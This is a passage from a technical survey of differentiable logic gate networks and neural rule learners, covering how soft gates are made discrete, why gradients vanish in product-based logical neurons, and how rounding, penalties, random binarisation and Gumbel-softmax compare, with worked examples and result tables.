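After training, each neuron keeps only the function with the largest share.

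Suppose the numbers for AND, OR and XOR are 2.00, 1.87 and 1.53, and the other 13 are so low that we can ignore them. The shares are then 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. For inputs of 0.8 and 0.6, the three functions give 0.48, 0.92 and 0.44, so the neuron outputs $0.40 \times 0.48 + 0.35 \times 0.92 + 0.25 \times 0.44 = 0.62$. The discrete neuron is an AND, since AND has the largest share. On true-or-false inputs, the two compare as follows:

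| Inputs | AND | OR | XOR | Soft neuron | Discrete neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

Rounding the soft neuron's output gives an OR, because OR and XOR are both true when just one input is true, and their combined share is larger than AND's. The discrete neuron is an AND because neither OR nor XOR has a larger share than AND on its own.

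More training may remove the disagreement. The derivative of the output with respect to the $i$-th number is $p_i(g_i - y)$. If the output for inputs 1 and 0 should be 0, gradient descent raises the number for AND in proportion to 0.24 and lowers those for OR and XOR in proportion to 0.14 and 0.10. After enough such examples, AND's share is close to 1 and the two neurons agree.

The last layer has many neurons for each class. A network that recognises digits might have 1,000 of them, 100 per digit, and its answer is the digit with the largest number of true outputs.

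### A design for speed

The design is mainly meant to make computation fast. Computer chips consist of such gates, so a discrete network runs without multiplication, and an ordinary processor can evaluate a gate for 64 examples at once. In 2022, a network of 48,000 gates correctly classified 97.69 per cent of the MNIST handwritten digits, at about 1.6 million images per second on a single processor core. A network of 384,000 gates reached 98.47 per cent. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the best result was only 62.14 per cent, with 5.12 million gates.

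Random wiring is poorly suited to photographs because neighbouring pixels belong together. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) replaced single gates with small trees of gates and applied each tree at every position in the image. They also gave the function "a", which copies a gate's first input, a starting share of about 90 per cent in each gate. With random starting values instead, the accuracy of one network fell from 84.99 to 76.18 per cent. Their largest network reached 86.29 per cent on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates, whereas an earlier binary network needed 29 times as many for the same accuracy. A smaller version with 80.17 per cent accuracy took 24 nanoseconds per image on a programmable chip.

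Random wiring is also wasteful for learning rules. On tic-tac-toe, a gate can begin to detect a winning line only if its two inputs are statements that X holds two of that line's three squares. Only 24 of the 351 possible pairs of the 27 statements meet this condition, so about 93 per cent of randomly wired first-layer gates cannot do this.

Later researchers made the wiring trainable by giving each gate several candidate inputs and learning which to use. *A Method for Optimizing Connections in Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) reports 98.14 per cent accuracy on MNIST for three layers of 4,000 gates with learned wiring, against 97.92 per cent for six layers of 8,000 with fixed wiring. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.83 per cent for a single layer of 1,000 gates with learned wiring,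 against 91.16 per cent for a single layer of 8,000 with fixed wiring.

### The gap between the soft and the discrete network

In a 2022 experiment on MNIST, keeping only each neuron's top function reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 per cent. The logic gate network's results on the tic-tac-toe pictures suggest that the loss can be much larger.

Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the discretisation gap on CIFAR-10, mainly with networks of 12 layers and 256,000 gates per layer. Discretising a trained network could reduce its accuracy by 3 per cent, and deeper networks had larger gaps. They also found that 49.81 per cent of the gates in a trained network still had their shares spread about as evenly across the possible functions as in an untrained one.

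Such gates can do a lot of harm. For any pair of true-or-false inputs, eight of the 16 functions return true, so a neuron with equal shares always outputs 0.5. Later layers learn to work with this nearly constant value. Discretisation then replaces the mixture with a single function that training has barely influenced, and the output may jump between 0 and 1.

As a remedy, Yousefi and colleagues add Gumbel noise to the 16 numbers at every training step and use only the winning function to compute the output. They take the gradient from the softmax, as in the straight-through estimator. This method reduced the gap by 98 per cent, left no gates unsettled, and reached the same discrete accuracy 4.5 times faster. The noise alone narrowed the gap, and computing the output with only the winning function narrowed it further but slowed training a little.

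They attribute the improvement to a smoother loss. If $\tau$ is the temperature of the softmax, the noise adds approximately

$$\frac{\pi^2}{12\tau^2}\,\text{tr}(H)$$

to the average loss, where $\text{tr}(H)$, the sum of the second derivatives, measures how sharply the loss curves. Training therefore favours flat regions, where a small change to the weights does little damage. But the approximation leaves out terms that grow like $1/\tau^3$, so it is reliable only for large $\tau$, and training was fastest at $\tau = 0.25$. The measured reduction in the gap is more convincing than this explanation of it.

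*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, September 2026) proved that settled gates are not necessarily the right ones. The proof uses neurons whose outputs are added up. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each with a share of 0.99 for "always false" and 0.01 for "always true", and the correct total is 100. The soft network is perfect, because $10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100$. Keeping only the function with the largest share makes every neuron false and the total 0, although a discrete network with 100 true neurons would also be perfect. The example is artificial, but logic gate networks do add up outputs to score their classes.

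Gerlach's own method, TaskFreeze, fixes the neurons' functions one by one during training. To estimate how fixing a neuron's function would change the loss, it multiplies the resulting change in the neuron's output by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. If the estimated change in loss stays negative over several checks, the neuron permanently keeps its top function. The table compares TaskFreeze's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of two simpler procedures.

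| Network | All gates fixed after training | All gates fixed at once during training | TaskFreeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact-S | 64.63 | 66.41 | 66.25 |
| Compact-M | 67.67 | 69.26 | 69.34 |
| TreeLogicNet-S | 59.29 | 60.50 | 60.76 |
| TreeLogicNet-M | 70.49 | 71.15 | 71.31 |

TaskFreeze improves on the usual procedure by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points, but fixing all the gates at once works about as well. Gerlach concludes that training with discrete gates helps on its own, and that choosing when to fix each gate adds little.

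### Learning the thresholds and the wiring as well

Yue and Jha's *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (2024) adapted the design to produce readable rules from tables of data. In their differentiable logic networks, the first layer turns each measurement into several true-or-false conditions with trainable thresholds. Each logical neuron then learns its function and its two inputs, with a separate softmax for each of the three choices. The last layer learns which neurons count towards which class.

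Training all of this together is difficult, so the 2024 version alternates between two phases, one for the thresholds and functions and one for the wiring. It also restricts each neuron to eight functions and eight candidate inputs. After training, the computer algebra program SymPy simplifies the formulas. This removes any condition whose threshold has moved outside the range of the data, because such a condition is constant.

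Learned wiring sometimes makes a large difference. On letter recognition, the network with learned wiring had an average accuracy of 69.1 per cent over the 26 classes, compared with 42.2 for a logic gate network and 94.7 for an ordinary network. On kidney disease, all three scored above 99 per cent. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025) extends the method to predicting numbers by giving each rule a weight and adding the weights of the rules that hold. Over 15 datasets, the extended method explained 81.0 per cent of the variance on average, about the same as an ordinary network (80.8) and less than XGBoost (85.2).

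The largest test is on time series. In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (August 2025), Yue and Jha summarised each series by up to 40 statistics and trained networks on 51 datasets. They measured the computation each prediction needs by counting basic gate operations. The table gives averages over ten runs with 40 statistics, and accuracy weights every class equally.

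| Method | Accuracy | Gate operations per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.723 | 901 |
| Ordinary network | 0.779 | 13.4 million |
| Differentiable logic network | 0.787 | 63,700 |
| Random forest | 0.792 | 117,000 |
| Support vector machine | 0.795 | 24.3 million |

The logic network ranks first, with an accuracy of 0.811, when the methods are compared by the best of their ten runs. That figure is too optimistic, because the best runs were chosen by their accuracy on the test data. This selection also helps the logic network more than the support vector machine, since the network's results vary more between runs.

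### Three operations instead of sixteen

Researchers disagree about how many functions should be available to each neuron. The 2022 experiments with logic gate networks always performed best with all 16, while Yue and Jha found that a subset of eight made training easier. *Predicate Neuron* (Konstantoulas, Loi and Sgarbas, October 2026) uses only AND, OR and XOR, and negations have to come from the inputs. One trainable number, $\theta$, determines which function the neuron performs. The neuron is an AND if $\theta$ is below 0.25, an OR from 0.25 up to 0.75, and an XOR above that.

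The step from one operation to the next has no useful derivative, so the backward pass uses a smooth mixture. AND, OR and XOR sit at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the share of each falls with the square of its distance from $\theta$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-(\theta - a_i)^2/T}}{\sum_j e^{-(\theta - a_j)^2/T}}, \qquad a = (0,\ 0.5,\ 1).$$

With $T = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.36$, the shares are 0.25, 0.74 and 0.01. The neuron computes a plain OR, but the gradient can still move $\theta$ towards AND.

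The order of the operations is well chosen. $\theta$ must pass through OR to get from AND to XOR or back, and for a single neuron with true-or-false inputs, OR fits better than the wrong operation it started from. If OR fitted worse, $\theta$ could get trapped. When the right operation is XOR, AND is wrong whenever at least one input is true, but OR is wrong only when both are. When the right operation is AND, XOR makes the same mistakes as AND did in the first case, but OR is wrong only when exactly one input is true.

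In the simplest test, three neurons received the right pairs of inputs and had to learn one operation each. Their values of $\theta$ ended at 0.12, 0.36 and 0.85, which a reader can immediately recognize as AND, OR and XOR. A harder test was parity, which requires deciding whether the number of true inputs among 20 is odd or even. A network of these neurons solved it. Logic gate networks did not at any learning rate, even though a logic gate network with XOR in every neuron gives the right answer.

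Adding the neurons to ordinary networks made less difference. A convolutional network for MNIST went from 99.29 to 99.30 per cent.

One of the published interpretations also appears to be wrong. The network had to learn a function that changes abruptly at −200 and 200, and Konstantoulas and colleagues interpret one of its learned conditions as "x is less than 200". With their printed weights, that condition is the sigmoid of $0.066x - 11.6$, which exceeds 0.5 only when $x$ is *above* 176. Another condition, which they interpret as "x is larger than −200", becomes true at about −160. The XOR of the two is therefore true between −160 and 176, whereas they describe it as "below −200 or above 200". Even when the operation is easy to read, a reader can misunderstand the rule if its conditions are unclear. Konstantoulas and colleagues say that they have not yet measured how explainable their neuron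 is.

### How long the formulas are

A doctor can dispute one rule of a DNF formula without considering the others, but formulas from gate networks are harder to split into parts that can be judged separately. With five layers, a single output can depend on 32 inputs through 31 nested operations. If these include XOR, making one condition true may raise or lower the output, depending on the other conditions. In a logic gate network, each class also has many such formulas, and the reader has to count how many of them are true.

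In defence of the design, a richer set of operations can make a formula much shorter. Parity over ten statements takes nine XORs, but a DNF formula for it needs 512 conjunctions of ten conditions each. Simplifying the formula also removes many gates. For example, "(a and b) or (a and not b)" is just "a", and in a trained CIFAR-10 network many of the gates in the middle layers only copied or negated one input. Learning the wiring also helps, because a network that can find the relevant inputs needs fewer gates.

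The reported sizes give this defence only limited support. Before simplification, the logic gate networks reported in 2022 had 72 gates on MONK-3, the imaginary-robot problem, where the true rule takes three operations. They had 1,280 gates on the census data for predicting income and at least 48,000 on images.

For time series, Yue and Jha show two simplified networks for the same dataset. One uses 8 of 25 inputs and is 99.8% accurate, and the other uses 6 of 20 and is 94.4% accurate. Both are small enough to draw as a diagram, but they may not be typical. The average network needs 63,700 gate operations per prediction, compared with 901 for a single decision tree. Some of the network's operations compare measurements with thresholds or add up scores, so the formulas themselves contain fewer than 63,700 operations.

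## Whether gradients reach the weights of a logical neuron

A network that can express the right rule may still fail to learn it, because the error at its output produces no gradient at the weights that caused it. Perreault and colleagues, who use the product AND, call its vanishing gradient "notorious". The severity of the problem depends mainly on how many conditions are false at once.

### One false condition or two

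In the product AND, a condition with truth degree $x_j$ and gate weight $m_j$ contributes the factor $f_j = 1 - m_j(1 - x_j)$. The derivatives of the output are

$$
\frac{\partial\,\text{AND}}{\partial m_j} = -(1 - x_j)\prod_{k \neq j} f_k, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{AND}}{\partial x_j} = m_j\prod_{k \neq j} f_k.
$$

A gate's gradient contains the factors of all the other conditions, so the gate learns from an example only to the extent that the rest of its rule is true. If the gate's own condition is true, its gradient is zero because $1 - x_j$ is zero.

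Suppose a tic-tac-toe network has learned the wrong rule "squares 1, 2 and 4 all hold an X", with the gates for those squares at 1 and all others at 0. On a board where X has won with squares 1, 2 and 3 and O holds square 4, only the rule's condition on square 4 is false. The derivative for that square's gate is −1, the largest magnitude it can have, so gradient descent lowers the gate. On a board where neither square 2 nor square 4 holds an X, the derivative for each of those squares' gates is multiplied by the other square's factor, which is 0. Both derivatives are therefore 0, and the board changes none of the rule's gates.

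A rule gets no gradient from a board on which two of its conditions are false. This is often harmless, because the rule can still learn from other boards. But some rules are dead, meaning that no example can correct them. "Square 1 holds an X, an O and a blank" is one, because exactly two of its conditions are false on every possible board.

While the gates are still between 0 and 1, the derivative shrinks with the number of inputs but doesn't reach zero. With 50 false inputs and gate weights of 0.5, the output is $0.5^{50}$, or about $10^{-15}$, and the derivative for each gate is only twice that size. At a learning rate of 0.01, the step is too small to change a 64-bit number near 0.5. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each gradient by its recent average size, which normally compensates for small gradients. However, it also adds a constant to the divisor, usually $10^{-8}$,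 and a gradient of $10^{-15}$ is negligible next to that.

The product OR has the opposite problem. Its derivative with respect to one rule's output is the product of $1 - T$ over all the other rules, where $T$ is a rule's truth degree, so it is zero whenever another rule is fully true. This is sensible for a positive example, because once one rule covers the example, the others need not, but it can do harm for a negative example. If two rules both wrongly have a truth degree of 1, neither receives any gradient through the OR.

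The choice of loss function can keep the product in an OR neuron from blocking gradients. For a negative example, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log(1 - y)$, where $y$ is the output of the OR. Since $1 - y$ is a product with one factor per rule, its logarithm is a sum with one term per rule, and the gradient for each rule's output doesn't depend on the other rules. But the logarithm only does this for the last operation in the network. In a DNF network the ANDs come before the OR, so they remain products and can still block gradients.

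### Which versions of AND pass a gradient

van Krieken and colleagues analysed the derivatives of many fuzzy operators. In their setting the formulas are fixed, and the gradient trains a neural network that judges whether the conditions are true. There are no gate weights, so their results concern only the derivative with respect to $x_j$.

Two defects in a fuzzy operator can block gradients. Its derivative may vanish, meaning that it is zero over a whole range of inputs, or the operator may be single-passing, meaning that at most one input at a time has a non-zero derivative. The minimum is single-passing, so a min-max network has only one active path. Łukasiewicz's AND passes a gradient to every input if the amounts by which the inputs fall short of 1 add up to less than 1, and to none otherwise.

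Their comparison also includes the Yager family, which combines the shortfalls in a different way:

$$T(a,b) = \max\Bigl(1 - \bigl((1-a)^p + (1-b)^p\bigr)^{1/p},\ 0\Bigr).$$

With $p = 1$ this is Łukasiewicz's AND, and with a very large $p$ it is close to the minimum. The nilpotent minimum, another candidate, equals the minimum if the two smallest inputs add up to more than 1, and is 0 otherwise. The table gives the share of combinations of truth degrees for which at least one condition gets a gradient.

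| Version of AND | Conditions that get a gradient | 2 conditions | 3 conditions | 10 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | The least true one | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Product | All | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yager, $p = 2$ | All or none | 79% | 52% | 0.25% |
| Nilpotent minimum | The least true one or none | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Łukasiewicz | All or none | 50% | 17% | 0.00003% |

The product looks best in the table, which does not show the size of the gradient. If truth degrees are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the product's average derivative is 0.5 for two conditions and 0.002 for ten. Van Krieken and colleagues also object that when both inputs are low, the product's derivatives are both small, even though the conjunction is clearly false and needs a large correction. In the Yager family with $p$ above 1, the less true input gets the larger derivative, which they consider more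 sensible. They recommend Yager's AND, with $p$ tuned to the task, but warn that its derivative may vanish on complex formulas for an entire training run.

This advice comes from an experiment with less clear-cut results. The researchers trained a network to classify handwritten digits, using labels for only 1 per cent of the images and some formulas about pairs of digits that add up to nine. Without the formulas, it classified about 95.2 per cent of test digits correctly. When the researchers changed only the AND and OR, Yager's version with $p = 1.5$ reached 97.0 per cent and the product only 20.3 per cent. But when all the operations came from the same fuzzy logic, the product was the best, at 96.1 per cent, and Yager's version with $p = 2$ had no gradient throughout training. The 20.3 per cent therefore seems to come from a bad combination of operators, not from the product alone. The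 ANDs in these formulas also joined only two conditions each, so the experiment is weak evidence about long conjunctions.

Later comparisons mostly favour the product. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), a network learning to read digits was given only the sum of the digits in two images. Accuracy was 91.7 per cent with the product and 82.9 per cent with the minimum. The paper attributes this to short rules rarely producing truth degrees close enough to zero to cause trouble. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) also reports that the product generally did best among the fuzzy logics, although on sums of longer numbers it missed the best solution in some runs because it treats all proofs as independent. *Time to Reason* (2026) found that on formulas about sequences of events, the minimum became less accurate and more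 erratic as the formulas grew. A smooth approximation to the minimum, such as the one in *ANDRE* (2026), is a possible compromise because it stays close to the smallest input and still gives the other inputs some gradient.

### A sum can saturate too

Pix2rule's neuron avoids long products, but its derivatives all contain the slope of its tanh, which is $1 - y^2$ for an output of $y$.

In an AND neuron with all weights equal to 1 and the bias at full strength, the value entering the tanh is 1 if all conditions hold, −1 if one fails, −3 if two fail and −5 if three fail. The slopes of the tanh at these values are 0.42, 0.42, 0.01 and 0.0002. So this neuron still learns a little when two conditions are false, whereas a product AND with fully open gates learns nothing.

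With many false conditions, however, the tanh passes back a much smaller gradient than the product. Fifty false conditions with weights of 0.5 bring the value entering the tanh to −49.5, where the slope is about $4 \times 10^{-43}$. Starting training with a weak bias prevents this only if the bias is weak enough for the number of inputs. For 100 conditions with weights of 0.5, half of them false, the slope is 0.0002 at $\delta = 0.1$ and 0.79 at $\delta = 0.01$.

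The tanh also saturates when a rule is true. With weights of 6 and all conditions satisfied, its slope is about 0.00002, so training can hardly correct a rule that is true when it should be false. By contrast, when a product AND outputs 1 instead of 0, every false input whose gate is closed has a derivative of −1, so training can quickly add one of these inputs as a missing condition.

### Reshaping the product

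The best-known remedy comes from the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification*, developed from their earlier product network. A logarithm turns a product into a sum, but the logarithm of a truth degree runs from 0 down to minus infinity, so they need a function that maps it back to the range from 0 to 1. The exponential would simply undo the logarithm. They chose a function that falls towards 0 much more slowly, so that a conjunction with the product $T$ outputs

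$$P(T) = \frac{1}{1 - \log T}.$$

The derivative for a gate is then

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial m_j} = -P^2\,\frac{1 - x_j}{f_j},$$

and the factors of the other conditions enter only through $P$. For 50 false inputs with gate weights of 0.5, $\log T$ is −34.7 and the output is 0.028. Each gate has a derivative of about −0.0016, a trillion times the size it has in the plain product.

The reshaping has three drawbacks. First, a conjunction whose product is 0.1 now outputs 0.30, so the output is no longer the probability that the product represents. Second, the reshaping makes the gradient larger only when $T$ is below about 0.08. Above that, $P^2$ is smaller than $T$ and the reshaped neuron learns more slowly than the plain one. Third, some gradients become very large. If the only false condition has a gate weight of 0.999, the derivative for its gate is −1 in the plain product and about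 −16 after reshaping. *sLTN* (2026) lists such exploding gradients as a problem of fuzzy operators, separate from vanishing and single-passing gradients.

Wang and colleagues found that a network using the plain product learned on small datasets but failed to learn on "activity", which has 561 measurements from smartphone sensors per example. With the reshaped product, it learned on all the datasets they show. In an extended account of RRL, *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (2023), the plain product also fails on a dataset of clothing images.

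Careful initial weights, which Payani and Fekri recommended in 2019, are not enough for data of this size. RRL turns each measurement into at least ten conditions, half of the form "above this value" and half "below this value", with the values chosen at random. The activity data therefore give at least 5,610 conditions, about half of which are false for any example. With all gates at 0.001, a neuron outputs $0.999^{2805}$, or 0.06, which leaves a usable gradient. But training can soon make the gradient too small to use, because when the output should be lower, all the false inputs have almost the same derivative and their gates rise together. If they rise from 0.001 to 0.01, the output falls to about $6 \times 10^{-13}$.

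The plain product can still work on a large dataset, as it did on one of Facebook pages with 4,714 true-or-false features. Wang and colleagues explain that fewer than 30 of the features are true for any page, and a false input has no effect on an OR, so the OR neurons in the first layer keep their gradients. This explanation does not cover the AND neurons in that layer, which still have more than 4,600 false inputs.

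*Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators* (2024) points out that reshaping only delays the vanishing of the gradient, which still shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the number of inputs. For 5,000 false inputs with gate weights of 0.5, the derivative is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, whereas the plain product would be too small for a computer to distinguish from zero.

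### Restarting dead rules

Reshaping is meant to keep every rule trainable. Another approach is to let some rules die and replace them. Perreault and colleagues reset rules after every epoch (one pass through the training data). Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, do the same in FLARE, a system that scores each class by adding up points from many short rules.

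A FLARE rule has at most three places, each of which selects one condition from all the candidates. The rule's truth degree is the product of the selected conditions' truth degrees. Most rules have a single condition, which receives its gradient however false it is, because no other factor multiplies it. In a longer rule, two conditions that are false on every training example block all gradients from the classification error. FLARE gives such a rule new random conditions after the epoch.

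For conditions such as "the person is married", FLARE also counts a false condition as 0.1 true in the backward pass, so that it weakens the gradient of the others without cutting it off. The gradient can still become very small, since a condition combined with two false ones gets one hundredth of the gradient it would get if both were true.

### Testing the remedies on 42 datasets

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tried RRL's reshaping in the backward pass of FLARE's longer rules on 42 tabular datasets. On average, macro-F1 fell by 0.13 points. It rose by more than half a point on 15 datasets, fell by more than half a point on 14, and changed by half a point or less on the other 13. There was no evidence of an effect (p = 0.98), and they kept the plain product.

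The derivatives give reason to expect this result. A product of two or three truth degrees is often above 0.08, where reshaping makes the gradient smaller. The test was also unlikely to find a large effect, because only 20 of the 120 rules in FLARE's standard model can have several conditions. In a separate experiment, adding 20 rules of up to two conditions to 100 single-condition rules raised macro-F1 by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant, so even a perfect gradient for these rules might not have changed the scores much.

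Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also replaced the product with Yager's AND, as van Krieken and colleagues had recommended. The average rule shrank from 1.29 conditions to 1.09, so most of the longer rules lost all but one of their conditions. The number of rules that decided at least one example fell by almost a third, from 27.8 to 19.6. They attribute these losses to the region where Yager's AND is exactly zero, because no gradient can bring a rule back from there.

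The formula supports their explanation. If one condition is completely false, its shortfall is already 1, so even a slight shortfall in another condition puts the rule in the flat region and stops learning. With the product, the false condition would still receive almost the full gradient. The flat region was less likely to be a problem in van Krieken and colleagues' experiment, because a neural network supplied the truth degrees, and its outputs are never exactly 0. In FLARE, conditions are often completely false, as "is low" is when a measurement is well outside the range for "low".

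These results suggest that gradients of exactly zero are a real problem, since even rules with two conditions suffered from them. Small gradients seem to be less of a problem than feared, at least when the product is short. FLARE never multiplies more than three truth degrees, however many candidates there are, whereas a neuron with a gate on every candidate multiplies one factor for each of them, even if the final rule is short. RRL's finished rules on the activity data have 6.7 conditions on average, but the neurons that learned them had thousands of inputs. The failure of the plain product on the activity data is more relevant to such neurons than FLARE's test, and it is a good reason to keep the reshaping.

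## When to make the network discrete: after training, gradually, or at every step

Even if every weight receives a usable gradient, training can end with gate weights such as 0.4, while a rule must either include a condition or leave it out. Suppose a product AND has three false conditions, each with a gate weight of 0.4. Its output is $0.6^3$, or about 0.22, which is close to false. Rounding the weights at 0.5 sets them all to 0, which removes the three conditions and raises the output to 1.

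Errors of this kind can ruin a network. Wang and colleagues trained their product network, MLLP, on 12 datasets, and the soft networks had a mean macro-F1 of 84.40 per cent. Rounding every gate at 0.5 reduced the mean to 47.31. On tic-tac-toe, the score fell from 99.77 to 38.06, slightly worse than always answering "X won". It fell by at least 16 points on nine of the 12 datasets.

One can look for a better way to round the weights after training, push them towards discrete values during training, or compute with discrete values from the start.

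### Rounding after training

Researchers make the neural DNF discrete after training. They prune the network, round each weight to 6 or −6 if its absolute value exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and to 0 otherwise, and then prune again. A neuron with weights of 5.1, −4.2, 0.8 and 0.3 keeps three conditions at $\tau = 0.5$, two at $\tau = 1$ and one at $\tau = 4.5$. The result changes only when $\tau$ passes the absolute value of a weight, so a network with 1,000 weights has at most 1,001 discrete versions. A program can try them all on the data and keep the best.

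Baugh and colleagues prune a trained agent by testing its connections one at a time. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, they delete a connection if removing it leaves the agent's path unchanged. If the agent chooses actions at random, they delete a connection if removing it shifts no action's probability by more than a set tolerance in any state. They repeat this until they complete a pass without deleting anything. After rounding, they replace the tanh with a step function so that the neurons output exactly −1 or 1.

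According to *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, researchers usually apply one threshold to every AND and OR neuron. This is crude because a weight's importance depends on the largest weight in the same neuron. For example, a neuron with two weights of 1 works well as an AND of two conditions, but a threshold of 2, chosen to suit neurons with larger weights, deletes both weights. *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features* (2022) uses a relative cut-off instead. Each of its conditions compares a weighted sum of measurements with a constant, as in "$0.4x_1 + x_3 > 1$", and the method drops any coefficient smaller than 2.5 per cent of the largest one in the same condition.

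Waiting until the end keeps training simple and lets the user compare each candidate set of rules with the soft network. But a threshold can only keep or delete a condition, so if a neuron is entangled, no threshold gives the right rule. However, MLLP's fall to 47.31 probably makes waiting look worse than it is, since Wang and colleagues used a single threshold and did not prune the network to compensate.

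### Sharpening during training

Rounding does less harm if the weights and truth degrees are already close to their discrete values. One way to get them there is to lower a temperature. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* does this for conditions of the form "measurement $x$ is above $t$", where $t$ is trainable and the truth degree, on the scale from −1 to 1, is

$$
p = \tanh\Bigl(\frac{x - t}{T}\Bigr).
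$$

The temperature $T$ falls during training, with values between 1 and 0.1. A measurement 0.5 above the cut point has a truth degree of 0.46 at $T = 1$ and 0.9999 at $T = 0.1$. Examples far from the cut point can still move it at the high temperature, but only those close to it can at the low temperature, because the tanh is flat everywhere else. The temperature therefore has to fall slowly enough for the cut points to settle before the gradient disappears. Pix2rule applies the same kind of schedule to the bias by raising $\delta$.

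The other way is to add a penalty to the loss. Baugh and colleagues use

$$
|w|\,\bigl|6 - |w|\bigr|,
$$

which is zero only at −6, 0 and 6. Between 0 and 6 its slope is $6 - 2w$, so it pushes a weight below 3 down to 0 and a weight above 3 up to 6. In effect it contains a threshold of 3, but the classification loss can still overrule it. If an example needs a condition whose weight is 1, the gradient from the loss has to be strong enough to carry the weight up over the top of the penalty at 3. A strong penalty early in training would therefore fix whatever choices the random initial weights happened to suggest.

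Baugh and colleagues apply this penalty to the OR layer. A second penalty, $\bigl|1 - |c|\bigr|$, pulls the output $c$ of each AND neuron towards −1 or 1, and a third does the same for any conditions the network learns from images. Neither penalties nor temperatures guarantee discrete values. In the door-opening task, the agent whose rules contradicted one another had uneven weights in its OR layer, which the first penalty is meant to sharpen. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* also reports that entangled neurons often occur despite the penalty.

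### Rounding some or all of the weights at every step

Wang and colleagues' remedy for MLLP was to make most of the network discrete most of the time. Their method, random binarisation, works as follows:

1. Select a random share of the gate weights, and round these at 0.5.
2. Train the other weights for one epoch while the rounded ones stay fixed.
3. Restore the rounded weights to their earlier values, and select a new share.

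In the example with three gates at 0.4, suppose the method has rounded two of them to 0. The output is then 0.6 instead of 0.22. Most of this error did not show in the soft network's output, and now the remaining gate receives a large gradient to correct it.

With this method, the extracted rules had a mean macro-F1 of 86.98 per cent, compared with 47.31 per cent without it. They also scored higher than the soft network trained without it on six datasets, lower on three and the same on three. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the method's resemblance to dropout, a standard technique that prevents overfitting by switching off random parts of a network. On the board game Connect-4, shares between 0.7 and 0.9 worked well. If the share is too small, the soft and discrete networks diverge, and if it is close to 1, hardly any weights can be updated.

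The straight-through estimator rounds everything in the forward pass and uses a substitute derivative for the rounding in the backward pass. DR-Net applies it to the all-or-nothing output of each rule. Qiao and colleagues pass the gradient through this step unchanged, but set it to zero if the absolute values of the weights on failed conditions sum to more than 1. They report that this clipping improved their results.

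DR-Net also rounds each weight in its OR layer to 1 if it is positive and to 0 otherwise. *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators* uses the same threshold to choose each neuron's operation. Each neuron has a trainable number and is an AND if that number is positive and an OR otherwise.

Gradient grafting, which Wang and colleagues introduced with RRL in 2021, needs both networks at once. Let $\bar y$ be the output of the discrete network, $\hat y$ the output of the soft one, and $\theta$ the continuous weights from which both are computed. The update is

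$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L(\bar y)}{\partial \bar y}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial \theta}.
$$

The first factor measures how wrong the discrete network is, and the second measures how a change in the weights would affect the soft network. The product is not the gradient of any single loss function, so updates based on it are not guaranteed to reduce the loss. The practical argument for it is that it combines the error of the discrete network, which is the one people will use, with the derivatives of the soft network, because the discrete network has no useful derivatives.

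Gumbel-softmax sampling applies to a choice among several options, such as which condition fills a place in a rule. As *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) sets it out, one draws a random number $u_j$ between 0 and 1 for each option, turns it into Gumbel noise, and takes a softmax at temperature $\tau$:

$$
g_j = -\log(-\log u_j), \qquad \text{share}_j = \text{softmax}\Bigl(\frac{\log \pi + g}{\tau}\Bigr)_j,
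$$

where $\pi_j$ is the current probability of option $j$. If three options have noisy scores of 1.7, 2.1 and 0.2, their shares are 0.37, 0.55 and 0.08 at $\tau = 1$, and 0.02, 0.98 and 0.00 at $\tau = 0.1$. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) describes the two extremes. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the shares become an all-or-nothing choice that picks each option with its own probability, and as $\tau$ grows without limit, they become equal. The method combines sharpening with noise, and unlike the straight-through estimator it can use its true derivative. (The Gödel trick also adds noise at every step, but to a network of minimum and maximum.)

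### What happens to a weight of 0.4

The methods behave differently on a product AND with two conditions whose weights are 0.4 and 0.3. Both conditions are false on an input that the rule should reject, so the correct output is 0. Rounding the weights at 0.5 removes both conditions, and an AND with no conditions is always true, so the discrete network wrongly outputs 1. For each method, the table shows the gate value used in place of 0.4, the neuron's output, and the gradient of the squared error with respect to that weight. A negative gradient raises the weight.

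| Method | Gate in the forward pass | Output | Gradient for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft training, rounding at the end | 0.4 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
| Soft training with the penalty $m(1-m)$ | 0.4 | 0.42 | −0.39 |
| Sigmoid around 0.5, temperature 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.64 | −2.23 |
| Sigmoid around 0.5, temperature 0.01 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
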